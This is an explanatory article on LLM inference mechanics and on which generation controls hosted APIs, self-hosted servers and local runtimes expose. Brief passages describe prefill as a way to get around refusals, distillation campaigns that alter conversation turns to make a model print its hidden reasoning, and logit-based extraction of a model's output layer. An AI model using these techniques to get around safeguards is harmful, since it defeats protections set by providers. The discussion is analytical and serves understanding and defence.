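# Controls over model generation under hosted, self-hosted and local inference

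## What happens during generation, and where can someone intervene?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Running a trained model is called inference, and the software that does it is called an inference engine.

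Developers shape a model's output mainly through training, but inference also allows a good deal of control. Someone can filter the prompt, ban particular tokens, cut an answer short when a classifier flags it, or change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Each of these measures requires access to some part of the running computation, and users differ greatly in how much of it they can reach. A customer of a company's API (its programming interface) only sends and receives text, while someone with a model on their own laptop can, with some skill, reach the whole computation.

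### One request, step by step

When a user sends the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", the engine first wraps it in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, then converts the whole text into token numbers from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt comes from an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI research company Thinking Machines. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights (the trained numbers) Meta lets others download, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports that Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English text, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. At that rate, the prompt's 29 characters come to about seven tokens.

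Each token number then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model transforms layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama 3.1 models, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Because all the prompt tokens are available in advance, the engine can process them in parallel, in a phase called prefill. At the last position, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

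The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the answer has reached "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in" and only three tokens are possible, with invented logits of 2 for "Queens", 1 for "New" and 0 for "Far". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "Queens" rises to 87%. Engines handle a temperature of 0 as a special case and always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy sampling. If someone sets the logit of "Queens" to minus infinity, its probability becomes zero, and at a temperature of 1 "New" and "Far" rise to 73% and 27%. APIs that report probabilities usually give their logarithms, or logprobs.

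In sampling, the engine picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Most engines let the user adjust the distribution first. llama-cpp-d's *SamplerChain.sample* (2026), documentation for a programming interface to the engine llama.cpp, includes options for top-k (keeping only the k most likely tokens), top-p (keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p), repetition penalties, a bias on chosen logits, and grammars that allow only tokens that fit a formal syntax.

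The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the process until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the vLLM server, explains that this decoding phase cannot run in parallel across tokens because each token depends on the ones before it. This slows generation, but it also lets ordinary software apply safeguards between one token and the next.

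### The key-value cache

Tokens influence one another only through attention. At every layer the model derives a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights with another softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{t≤i} exp(q_i · k_t / √d)

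o_i = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij v_j

The d in the formula is the length of the query and key vectors. No token attends to later tokens, so a token's keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The engine can therefore compute them once and store them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. Without it, the engine would recompute the keys and values of the entire sequence at every step. According to *Caching*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's model library, the attention computation per step grows quadratically with sequence length without a cache and linearly with one.

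The price is memory. For a standard model,

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and engines commonly use 2 bytes per number. The product is 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for every token. A sequence of 8,192 tokens needs 1 GiB, to hold the context of about 32 kilobytes of English text. Bachkaniwala, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stream2LLM*, give about 4.0 GB for the same model at 32K tokens, which agrees. At the model's full window of 128K tokens a single request would take 16 GiB, roughly as much as the weights themselves at two bytes per parameter.

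A model's design affects the size of its KV cache per token more than its parameter count does. Kwon's group calculated 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older Meta model. Llama 3.1 405B has about thirty times as many parameters but needs only about 500 KB, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). It uses less memory because of grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector instead of separate keys and values, so the formula above does not apply to it. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists 1,152 bytes per token per layer for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 70B.

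Each cache entry depends on the text before it, so the same word at two places in a text has two different entries, as Kwon and colleagues point out. An engine can therefore safely cut entries off the end of the cache, but changing a token in the middle makes every later entry wrong. Bachkaniwala and colleagues faced this problem in a system where retrieved documents change while the model is processing them. Their engine keeps the entries for the opening text that the old and new inputs share and discards the rest. If it reused old entries without checking them, the model would attend to text that is no longer there.

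The same property lets requests share work through prefix caching. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang store the cache in blocks of usually 16 to 32 tokens, and a request that begins with the same tokens as an earlier one can reuse the existing blocks. *Tutti* (2026) reports that a prompt that hits the cache skips prefill, which lowers the cost per token by up to about 90%.

### What a generation checkpoint must contain

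To stop a generation and resume it later exactly where it was, an engine needs the tokens so far, the KV cache, the sampler settings and the random state. A saved copy of these is a generation checkpoint. (Developers also save checkpoints of a model's weights during training, which are something else.)

A server can rebuild the cache by running another prefill over the tokens, so keeping it is a convenience. When GPU memory runs out, serving engines routinely choose between discarding a request's cache to recompute it later and copying it to ordinary memory and back. The *Stream2LLM* system compares the recomputation time with twice the one-way transfer time and picks the faster option.

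Sampler settings include the temperature, the filters and anything the sampler has to remember. A repetition penalty depends on the tokens already in the answer, and a grammar constraint depends on how far the answer has advanced through the grammar. The random state is the current position of the random number generator. The original seed alone can't restore that position, because a generator restarted from its seed repeats the draws from the beginning of the answer. A safeguard that rewinds to find a better continuation has to change something, because an engine that restores everything, including the random state, will produce the same continuation again. At a temperature of 0, a fresh random state does not help either.

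The history of llama.cpp, a popular engine for personal computers, illustrates how fiddly saving and restoring generation state can be. An older version saved "rng, logits, embedding and kv_cache", according to a code comment in *llama : save and restore kv cache for single seq id* on GitLink, which mirrors the project's code. Later llama.cpp stopped saving the logits and instead recovered them on loading by running the last token again. According to release notes on NewReleases, the new function had a bug. It saved n−1 tokens in both the token list and the cache, so on loading the engine replayed a token the cache already held, one position too late. The fix was to list all n tokens and leave the cache at n−1.

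Truncating the cache is not enough to return some architectures to an earlier token. Recurrent models such as Mamba combine all earlier tokens into one running state, and models with sliding-window attention drop old entries as new ones arrive. The engine must therefore save a copy before that information is overwritten or dropped. llama-cpp-2, another interface to llama.cpp, has a flag for saving and restoring these partial states.

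Even a complete checkpoint does not guarantee the same text. Computers round when they add, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the last digits. On a shared server, that order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt at temperature 0 from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to GPU routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Deterministic generation was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26.

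Reusing a cache can also change the order of summation. In the essay's example, an engine works in blocks of 32. With 80 entries in the cache and 48 new tokens, it sums over five blocks, but it sums over four if it computes all 128 tokens afresh. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes SGLang's variation at temperature 0 to both batching and the prefix cache. Anyone who wants to confirm an answer by rerunning the generation has to control for both.

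### Six points of access

Someone can intervene at six points in the loop, listed here in the order a request passes through them. At each point, being able to see the state does not necessarily mean being able to change it.

| Point | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | See the full input, including text the software adds around the user's words | Add instructions, remove material, or supply the first words of the answer (response prefill) |
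| Activations | Run a probe, a small classifier that looks for a property such as harmful content | Steer the model, usually by adding a vector at some layer |
| KV cache | Inspect or copy the stored keys and values | Truncate, replace or restore entries |
| Logits | See how likely the model finds each possible next token | Ban, favour or reweight tokens with a logits processor, code that runs before the draw |
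| Chosen token | Check each token as it appears | Reject it, substitute another, or stop |
| Finished text | Classify the whole answer | Redact, replace or withhold it |

Software often has separate functions for reading values during generation and for changing them. llama-cpp-d's *LlamaContext.stateSetData* (2026) lists one function that returns logits, one that copies the engine's state out, and one that restores a saved state. A hosted service can also offer one kind of access without the other. It might report the logprobs of a few likely tokens without letting callers change them, or accept a bias on certain tokens without reporting any probabilities.

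Most safeguards read at one point in generation and write at another. A streaming classifier judges an answer while the model is still producing it. It reads the tokens and can write only by stopping the generation loop. A probe reads activations and may trigger the same stop. Someone with only read access can monitor generation and report a harmful answer as it forms, but cannot change or stop it.

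Changes also differ in how long they last. Kwon and colleagues describe activations as ephemeral. The engine uses them for one pass and then frees the memory, so a probe has to run during that pass or work from a copy. The cache persists, so if an operator steers the activations at one layer, the keys and values that later layers derive from them remain in the cache and keep influencing the answer after the steering stops. A change to the logits directly affects only one draw, but the sampled token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

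### Who can reach them

With a hosted model API, a company, called the provider, runs the model and exchanges only requests and responses with its customers. Whoever sends the request is the caller. A self-hosted server is inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, that an organisation runs for many users using model weights it holds itself. Whoever runs the inference software is the operator. A local runtime, such as llama.cpp on a laptop, runs the model on the user's own device, usually for that user alone.

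One party can fill several roles. The provider of a hosted API is also its operator, and someone who runs a model on their own laptop is both operator and caller. A business that builds a chatbot on a hosted API is still a caller, however many customers it has. An employee who uses her company's self-hosted server is also a caller, with only the access the operator gives her.

A safeguard may therefore be technically possible but unavailable to the person who wants to apply it. Suppose someone wants the model to back up twenty tokens and try again whenever a classifier flags the answer. In all three modes, the engine has the tokens, cache and sampler state needed to do this. The laptop's owner can write the code, and a provider can build the feature into its service. The provider's customer cannot add it, because the cache and random state never leave the provider's machines, and the APIs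 to the most capable models expose few of the six points. Similarly, developers who release their weights cannot add a safeguard to a copy running on someone else's hardware, because they have no access to its generation loop.

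## What can a customer of a hosted model API still control?

A customer of a hosted API fully controls the prompt but has little control over anything after it. Until recently, the large providers let customers adjust how the engine picked each token, and OpenAI and Google also reported token probabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withdrawn many of these controls from their newer models. Customers now have coarser settings, such as how much the model should reason before answering, what format the answer must take and how long the provider should cache a prompt.

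OpenAI offers text generation through two interfaces, an older one called Chat Completions and a newer one called Responses. Its newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on November 17, 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* sets out which settings they accept. Anthropic offers its Claude models through the Messages API and lists changes to it in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The two companies' rules are now similar:

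| Control | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic, newest Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Not available | Default values only |
| Logprobs | Not available | Never offered |
| Logit bias | No setting in the Responses API | Never offered |
| Response prefill | Not available | Rejected since Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Output format | Structured outputs | Structured outputs and strict tool inputs |
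| Prompt cache | Up to four writes per request, with a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours | Up to four checkpoints, lasting 5 minutes or 1 hour (Claude Haiku 5.5 on Amazon's cloud) |
| Reasoning | Effort level, summaries and an encrypted record | Effort level, summaries and an encrypted record |

### Sampling settings and logprobs

Most current models write intermediate text, called reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI customers can adjust the amount with a setting called reasoning effort, which ranges from "none" or "low" to "max", depending on the model. In the GPT-6 family, this setting also determines whether customers can control sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from their requests unless the effort is "none".

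GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their customers cannot use the sampling controls at all. OpenAI's *Changelog* stated this restriction when Astra came out on September 3, 2026. The GPT-6.2 models also reject "none". As of late 2026, an OpenAI customer who wants logprobs therefore has to choose a cheaper or older model and turn off its reasoning.

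Logprobs were already unreliable on some earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned alternative tokens at every setting up to five. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but failed with a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and the same error from GPT-5.4 mini. Users complained that the generic error message left them unable to tell whether the failure was a bug or a deliberate restriction.

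Anthropic never offered logprobs, but it offered sampling settings. Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, was the first Claude model to reject non-default values for temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic reports that on August 20 it removed all three from the standard methods in version 1.0 of its Python library.

Google went from promoting logprobs to dropping them within about a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) showed developers how to get the logprobs of each chosen token and up to 20 alternatives from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return logprobs, with no reason given. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, and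 this one does not establish whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs.

In a second forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked about the lack of a logprobs field in Google's newer Interactions API. The reply again described the omission as intended. Google had removed the list of candidate answers to give developers a single answer. That explains the simpler response format but not the missing logprobs, which an API could still attach to a single answer.

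Some other providers kept more of the old controls, at least through 2025. DeepSeek's API returned logprobs from its ordinary chat model but gave an error if a customer requested them from its reasoning model. OpenAI's customers likewise lost logprobs when they turned reasoning on. xAI's API had logprobs fields. DeepSeek and Mistral both let customers mark a final assistant message as a prefix for the model to continue.

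### Prefill and output formats

Developers used response prefill, writing the first words of the model's answer themselves, to control the answer's format. For example, a developer who needs a label in JSON can start the answer with an opening brace and the field name, and the model will usually fill in the value without an introduction. Attackers also used prefill, because a model that would otherwise refuse a request may comply if its answer already begins by agreeing to help.

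Claude was the best-known model family that accepted prefilled answers until Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, began rejecting them. OpenAI's chat interfaces treat an assistant message in the request as conversation history, so the model starts a new answer after it. OpenAI's legacy Completions interface continues raw text, but GPT-6 Astra does not run on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

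Customers can now control much of an answer's format through structured outputs. The customer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and values an answer may contain, and the provider's engine enforces it, usually by ruling out tokens that would break the format. Dong's demonstration, for example, restricts a classifier to "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". A schema is little help when the developer wants the model to continue a half-written paragraph in the same voice.

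Anthropic has also removed the option to force tool calls from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on September 1, 2026. Tools are functions that the customer's software runs at the model's request. Customers could once require Claude to call a particular tool or at least one of the available tools, but these two models reject both settings. Customers can still ban tool calls or let the model decide whether to make them. They can also require a call's inputs to fit a schema, but this does not make the model call the tool.

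Earlier Claude models already blocked prefill, sampling changes and forced tool calls, entirely or almost entirely, when reasoning was switched on. Fable 5.1 reasons on every request, so these restrictions now apply all the time.

### Reasoning that customers hold but cannot read

Providers have reduced what customers see of a model's reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, with the full text encrypted. Many later Claude models can return reasoning blocks with no readable text, and Anthropic charges the same for them. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning but offers summaries on request, though customers may first have to verify their organisation to get them from the latest models.

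Customers have also lost direct control over the length of the reasoning. They could once give Claude a budget in tokens, but Claude 4.7 and later models reject such budgets, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Customers choose an effort level instead.

The model needs the encrypted reasoning to continue a long task, so an application that manages its own conversation history receives a block of it with each answer and sends it back with the next request. The block sits on the customer's computer, but only the provider can decrypt it.

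Until August 2026, a Claude customer could edit the conversation around such a reasoning block. For example, if a coding assistant read a 50-page log in its second turn, the developer could replace the log with a two-sentence summary by the tenth. This would save money, since every request includes the whole history and the customer pays for it each time. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help-centre article, describes a new check that blocks such edits. The API compares the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the earlier messages with those that produced the reasoning block, and returns an error if anything differs.

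The customer can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead of getting the error. The API then drops the first mismatched block and every reasoning block after it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation. The customer does not pay for dropped blocks, but the model may have to redo that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can increase output tokens significantly and recommends removal only as a stopgap.

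The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation (training one model on another's output) there.

OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, but its API removes the reasoning and lets the request go through. The response lists a reason for each removal, such as an edited prefix or a different end user. OpenAI's check is also more tolerant in that a developer can delete whole items from the history without triggering it, as long as the remaining items are unchanged. Rewriting the log from the example above would trigger it.

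Both companies also limit which models can reuse the reasoning. OpenAI's API removes it when the customer switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. Anthropic lets newer models read the reasoning of older ones but does not let older models read reasoning from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. On four of Anthropic's latest models, a reasoning block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this is partly for privacy, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information in the reasoning.

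These rules affect ordinary software. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses, such as shortening long conversations, inserting reminders and changing the available tools. It has built server-side replacements, including a beta tool that summarises older turns. Developers can still shorten a conversation, but only in ways the provider supports.

A customer can still go back to an earlier turn. The checks cover only what comes before a reasoning block, so the customer can, for example, discard the last three turns and ask a different question without invalidating the older reasoning. This rewinding is coarse because the customer can return to the boundary between two turns but cannot return to the middle of an answer or recover the sampler's random state.

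### Adding instructions while the model is working

OpenAI has added a way to send the model further instructions while it is still generating, described in *Mid-turn steering*. The feature works with the GPT-6 family over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. It is unrelated to activation steering, which changes the values computed inside the network.

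In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a project plan for a task-tracking app. While the model is working, the user adds that one developer should be able to finish the project in two weeks. The server queues this message and confirms it has arrived, though the model may not have seen it yet. The server lets the model finish the current piece of output and waits for any tools running on OpenAI's side to finish. It then starts a new response that includes the added instruction. If this cuts the first response short, the server marks that response as incomplete.

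Steering adds text to the context without changing the text already sent or undoing the model's earlier actions. If the model has called a tool to email the plan to a client, the new instruction cannot recall the email or cancel a tool that has already started. Steering is enough for a user who changes their mind about the size of a project, but a safeguard that has detected a harmful passage would need to remove it from the context, which steering does not do.

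An added instruction can also get lost. The queue exists only for the current connection, so if the connection drops, the application has to work out from its own records whether the model received the instruction.

### Prompt caching as a discount

Prompt caching is the only feature of a hosted API that comes close to giving customers control over the KV cache. OpenAI describes a form of prefix caching, in which later requests reuse the stored key and value tensors for the beginning of a prompt. The customer can mark where a reusable section ends, choose a minimum lifetime and have OpenAI prepare the cache before the first question arrives. Caching lowers the price and often makes responses start sooner, and the customer also gets a count of the cached tokens. The tensors stay on OpenAI's machines, and the customer cannot read, copy or change them.

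For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write a section to the cache for at least 30 minutes. Since October 2026 customers of the Responses API can also pay 2.5 times the ordinary price for at least 12 hours. On the GPT-6.2 models a later read costs 0.05 times the ordinary price. If w is the write rate and r the read rate, the cost of using the same section in N requests, as a multiple of processing it once without a cache, is

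C(N) = w + (N − 1) × r

At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million input tokens, sending a 100,000-token manual costs $0.80 per request without caching. With caching, it costs $1.00 the first time and $0.04 each time after that, so ten requests in quick succession cost $1.36 instead of $8.00.

The choice of lifetime matters when requests are further apart. Suppose an application uses the same manual once an hour for four hours. A 30-minute cache entry expires before each reuse, so the application pays for four writes. These cost 5 times the ordinary price of processing the manual once, compared with 4 times without a cache. With a 12-hour entry, the application pays for one write and three reads, which cost 2.65 times the ordinary price.

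Anthropic's prices have a similar structure, and cache reads on Claude Fable 5.1 cost 0.025 times the ordinary input price. According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, customers using Claude Haiku 5.5 on Amazon's cloud platform can set up to four cache checkpoints, each at least 512 tokens into the prompt and lasting 5 minutes or 1 hour.

OpenAI says that the cache lifetime a customer pays for determines which requests qualify for the lower price, but does not guarantee that every such request reuses stored tensors. The cached states sit on individual machines, and during busy periods a request can go to a machine that does not have the right entry. OpenAI may also keep entries for longer than the chosen minimum, so a customer with confidential data cannot rely on the 30-minute setting as a deletion deadline.

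Caching also gives customers a financial reason to leave the history unchanged, because an edit near the start of a prompt makes the cache unusable for everything after it. OpenAI and Anthropic now let developers change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation by adding an item to the history, which leaves the earlier part intact. An application written to save money through caching will therefore avoid many of the edits that the new reasoning checks forbid.

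### What logits reveal about a model's weights

One reason to restrict logits and logprobs is that they reveal part of the model itself. At the last step, a model turns an internal vector h into one logit per token by multiplying it by a matrix W, the output layer:

z = W h

The vector h has d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension, and z has one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 128,000 logits come from only 4,096 numbers, so they cannot all vary independently.

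For example, suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output layer produces the logits (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂). Because the third logit is always the sum of the first two, if someone plotted the logits from many different prompts as points in three-dimensional space, all the points would lie on one plane. A plane has two dimensions, so the observer could conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

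The same reasoning works at full size. Someone who collects the logits from n prompts can place them side by side in a matrix Z. If H holds the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Z = W H, and so rank(Z) ≤ d

The rank of Z is the number of independent directions in the data. With more than d sufficiently varied prompts, it equals d. In practice, rounding errors make the rank hard to determine directly, so researchers look at the singular values of Z, which measure how far the data extends in each direction. These values drop sharply after the first d.

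The columns of Z also span the same space as the columns of W. This gives away the output layer up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A,

W h = (W A)(A⁻¹ h)

so W and WA produce exactly the same logits, and no amount of output can tell them apart. Logprobs leak almost as much. The logprob of token i is z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), which subtracts the same number from every logit in a given output. The difference between two tokens' logprobs is therefore the same as the difference between their logits.

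Two research groups applied this to commercial models in 2024. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the full output layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension but did not publish it, and they estimated that extracting the model's whole output layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that dimension at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's group told them about the attack.

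The output layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 524 million parameters, or about 6.5% of the total. Someone who knew only the output layer could not run the model, because they would still lack the 32 layers that do most of the computation.

Finlayson's group also pointed out that this leak can help customers. Each model's logits occupy their own subspace, which works as a signature. A customer with access to logprobs could use it to check which model produced an answer or to detect an unannounced model change. Customers lose that check when a provider withdraws logprobs.

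### Why access shrank

The main reason providers have given for their restrictions is distillation, which they cite for the rules about reasoning. According to Anthropic's article, people running distillation campaigns alter earlier turns of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, then train another model on the result, often using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic says the copied model can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI likewise describes removing reasoning from altered or transferred conversations as one of its safeguards against distillation.

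The argument is plausible, because written reasoning shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic claims only that the check makes such campaigns harder, and it gives no figures for how much. Any paying customer can still get the final answers, which are also useful training data. Apart from any concern for safety, both companies have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models.

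OpenAI's guides list temperature, top-p and logprobs as unsupported but give no reason, and Google's forum replies do not explain the loss of logprobs on Gemini 3.x, so readers have to infer the reasons.

Distillation is a reasonable guess for logprobs. In the Feynman example, a student trained on the text sees only the word that the engine happened to pick, such as "Queens". A student trained on the probabilities learns how likely all three candidates were from a single request. In standard notation, where p_i is the original model's probability for token i and q_i the student's, the student minimises

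−Σ_i p_i log q_i

instead of −log q for the one sampled token. Even the top few logprobs therefore make each request more valuable to someone copying the model.

The dates don't fit well with another possible motive, protecting the output layer's weights from extraction. Google promoted logprobs in July 2025, more than a year after the extraction papers, so it evidently thought then that it could offer them safely. Preventing extraction also doesn't explain the loss of temperature and top-p, which change how the engine samples and reveal no logits by themselves.

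The spread of reasoning models explains more of the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 rules tie all of these settings to reasoning effort, and according to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread, reasoning models do not support logprobs. Providers train and test reasoning models under particular sampling settings, and a customer who changed the temperature would change the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. A bad setting could degrade thousands of hidden tokens that the customer pays for. Prefill also works poorly with reasoning, because it fixes the start of the answer before the model has worked the answer out. It is also a known way to get around refusals, which gives providers a safety reason to remove it.

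### Confidence scores without logprobs

Users who relied on logprobs to decide when to trust a model lose the most. In an example from Dong's article, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as neutral, with a logprob of −0.0214. The logprobs of "Positive" and "Negative" were −4.8219 and −5.6293. Exponentiating the three values gives probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. An application could use these probabilities to accept any label above 90% automatically and send the rest to a person. It could also flag cases where the top two labels had similar probabilities.

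Logprobs measure how likely the model was to write a token, not how likely the token was to be right. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report found that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, but much less closely afterwards. Dong also suggests averaging the logprobs of an answer to judge whether retrieved documents support it. In his demonstration, the average was highest when the system had retrieved the right text. But a model could also score well by copying an error from a bad document. Careful users had to check their thresholds against examples with known answers.

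Reasoning makes logprobs harder to interpret. If x is the question, y the answer and r the hidden reasoning, then the overall probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

A logprob reported after the reasoning measures only how likely the answer is given the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose the reasoning concludes "Neutral" in 60% of attempts and "Negative" in the rest, and the model then almost always gives that label as its answer. The logprob would correspond to a probability of nearly 100% each time. Users therefore could not simply reuse their old thresholds, even if providers restored logprobs on reasoning models.

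A customer can ask the same question several times and count the answers. This captures the uncertainty in the reasoning, but it is expensive and imprecise. With n independent attempts, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true probability of 90% and 20 attempts, that is about 6.7 percentage points, so the customer would struggle to tell 90% from 80%. A label with a probability of 0.8%, like "Positive" in Dong's example, would appear about once in 124 attempts.

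The bill grows with the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a classification takes 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including reasoning, it costs $0.003. A company with a million reviews would pay $3,000 to classify each one once and $60,000 to classify each one 20 times. Caching would not lower the bill, because the prompt is shorter than OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum.

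Customers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This costs almost nothing, but the model generates the answer as text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities. For simple classification, a cheaper model with reasoning switched off, such as GPT-6 Luna, may be better because OpenAI still allows logprobs with that setting.

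## What does running your own inference server add?

An organisation that needs controls that hosted APIs have withdrawn can download an open-weight model and run it on its own server. Common engines for this are vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA develops for its GPUs. All three let an operator see far more of the model's token probabilities than a hosted API reports, and change the logits before each token is sampled. vLLM and SGLang can also return activations. Most of these controls require a start-up option and perhaps a short piece of code. But the engines are fast because they process many users' requests together, and the techniques they use make some controls slow or difficult to implement.

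### What the engines offer without changes to their source code

| Control | vLLM | SGLang (current documentation) | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Top-k or the whole vocabulary (Completions interface, v0.29.0) | Top-k with no cap at 20, or the tokens a caller names | Full logits (current documentation) |
| Prompt logprobs | Yes, but without prefix caching | Yes | Full logits (current documentation) |
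| Custom logits processor | A class that vLLM loads at start-up (v0.33.0) | Code that arrives with a request | An object in each request's settings (v0.21.0rc0) |
| Activations | Files on the server (since v0.18.0) | Part of the response | Only outputs that the model's code defines |
| KV cache | Offloading and transfer between servers | Offloading and transfer between servers | Offloading and a connector for custom transfers |

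The version matters because the engines change quickly. vLLM's release notes for *v0.29.0* list 594 commits from 277 contributors. That release made Model Runner V2 the default for all models. Model Runner V2 is a rewrite of the component that prepares each batch and samples from it. It did not support logits processors when the developers announced it in vLLM's *Model Runner V2* in March 2026. It now supports them through a new interface, and vLLM's development version rejects processors written for the old one. An operator with a safeguard written for the old interface may have to rewrite it before upgrading.

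**Logprobs.** vLLM can report either logprobs or logits, taken before or after the engine applies bans, temperature and other adjustments. By default it reports logprobs from before these adjustments. If an operator bans "Queens" in the earlier Feynman example, the default report still shows "Queens" at 67%, although the engine can no longer choose it. To confirm that the ban works, the operator has to start the server in "processed" mode, which shows "Queens" at zero and "New" at 73%.

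Requesting more logprobs also increases run time and the amount of data returned. An apparently automated answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, says that the default limit is 20 alternatives, that the operator can raise it, and that run time grows almost in proportion to the number requested. Logprobs for Llama 3's whole vocabulary take up about half a megabyte per generated token at four bytes per number, or half a gigabyte for a 1,000-token answer. SGLang lets a caller name the tokens whose logprobs it should return, which reduces the data and is enough for many purposes. For example, a sentiment classifier with three one-token labels needs only three numbers.

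Prompt logprobs measure how predictable each input token was to the model. To produce them, vLLM ignores the prefix cache and processes the whole prompt again, so an application that checks a 100,000-token manual this way has to run the full prefill every time. TensorRT-LLM can return the logits for every prompt token, according to NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*. For a model with Llama 3's vocabulary and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the logits would take up about 4.2 GB at four bytes each.

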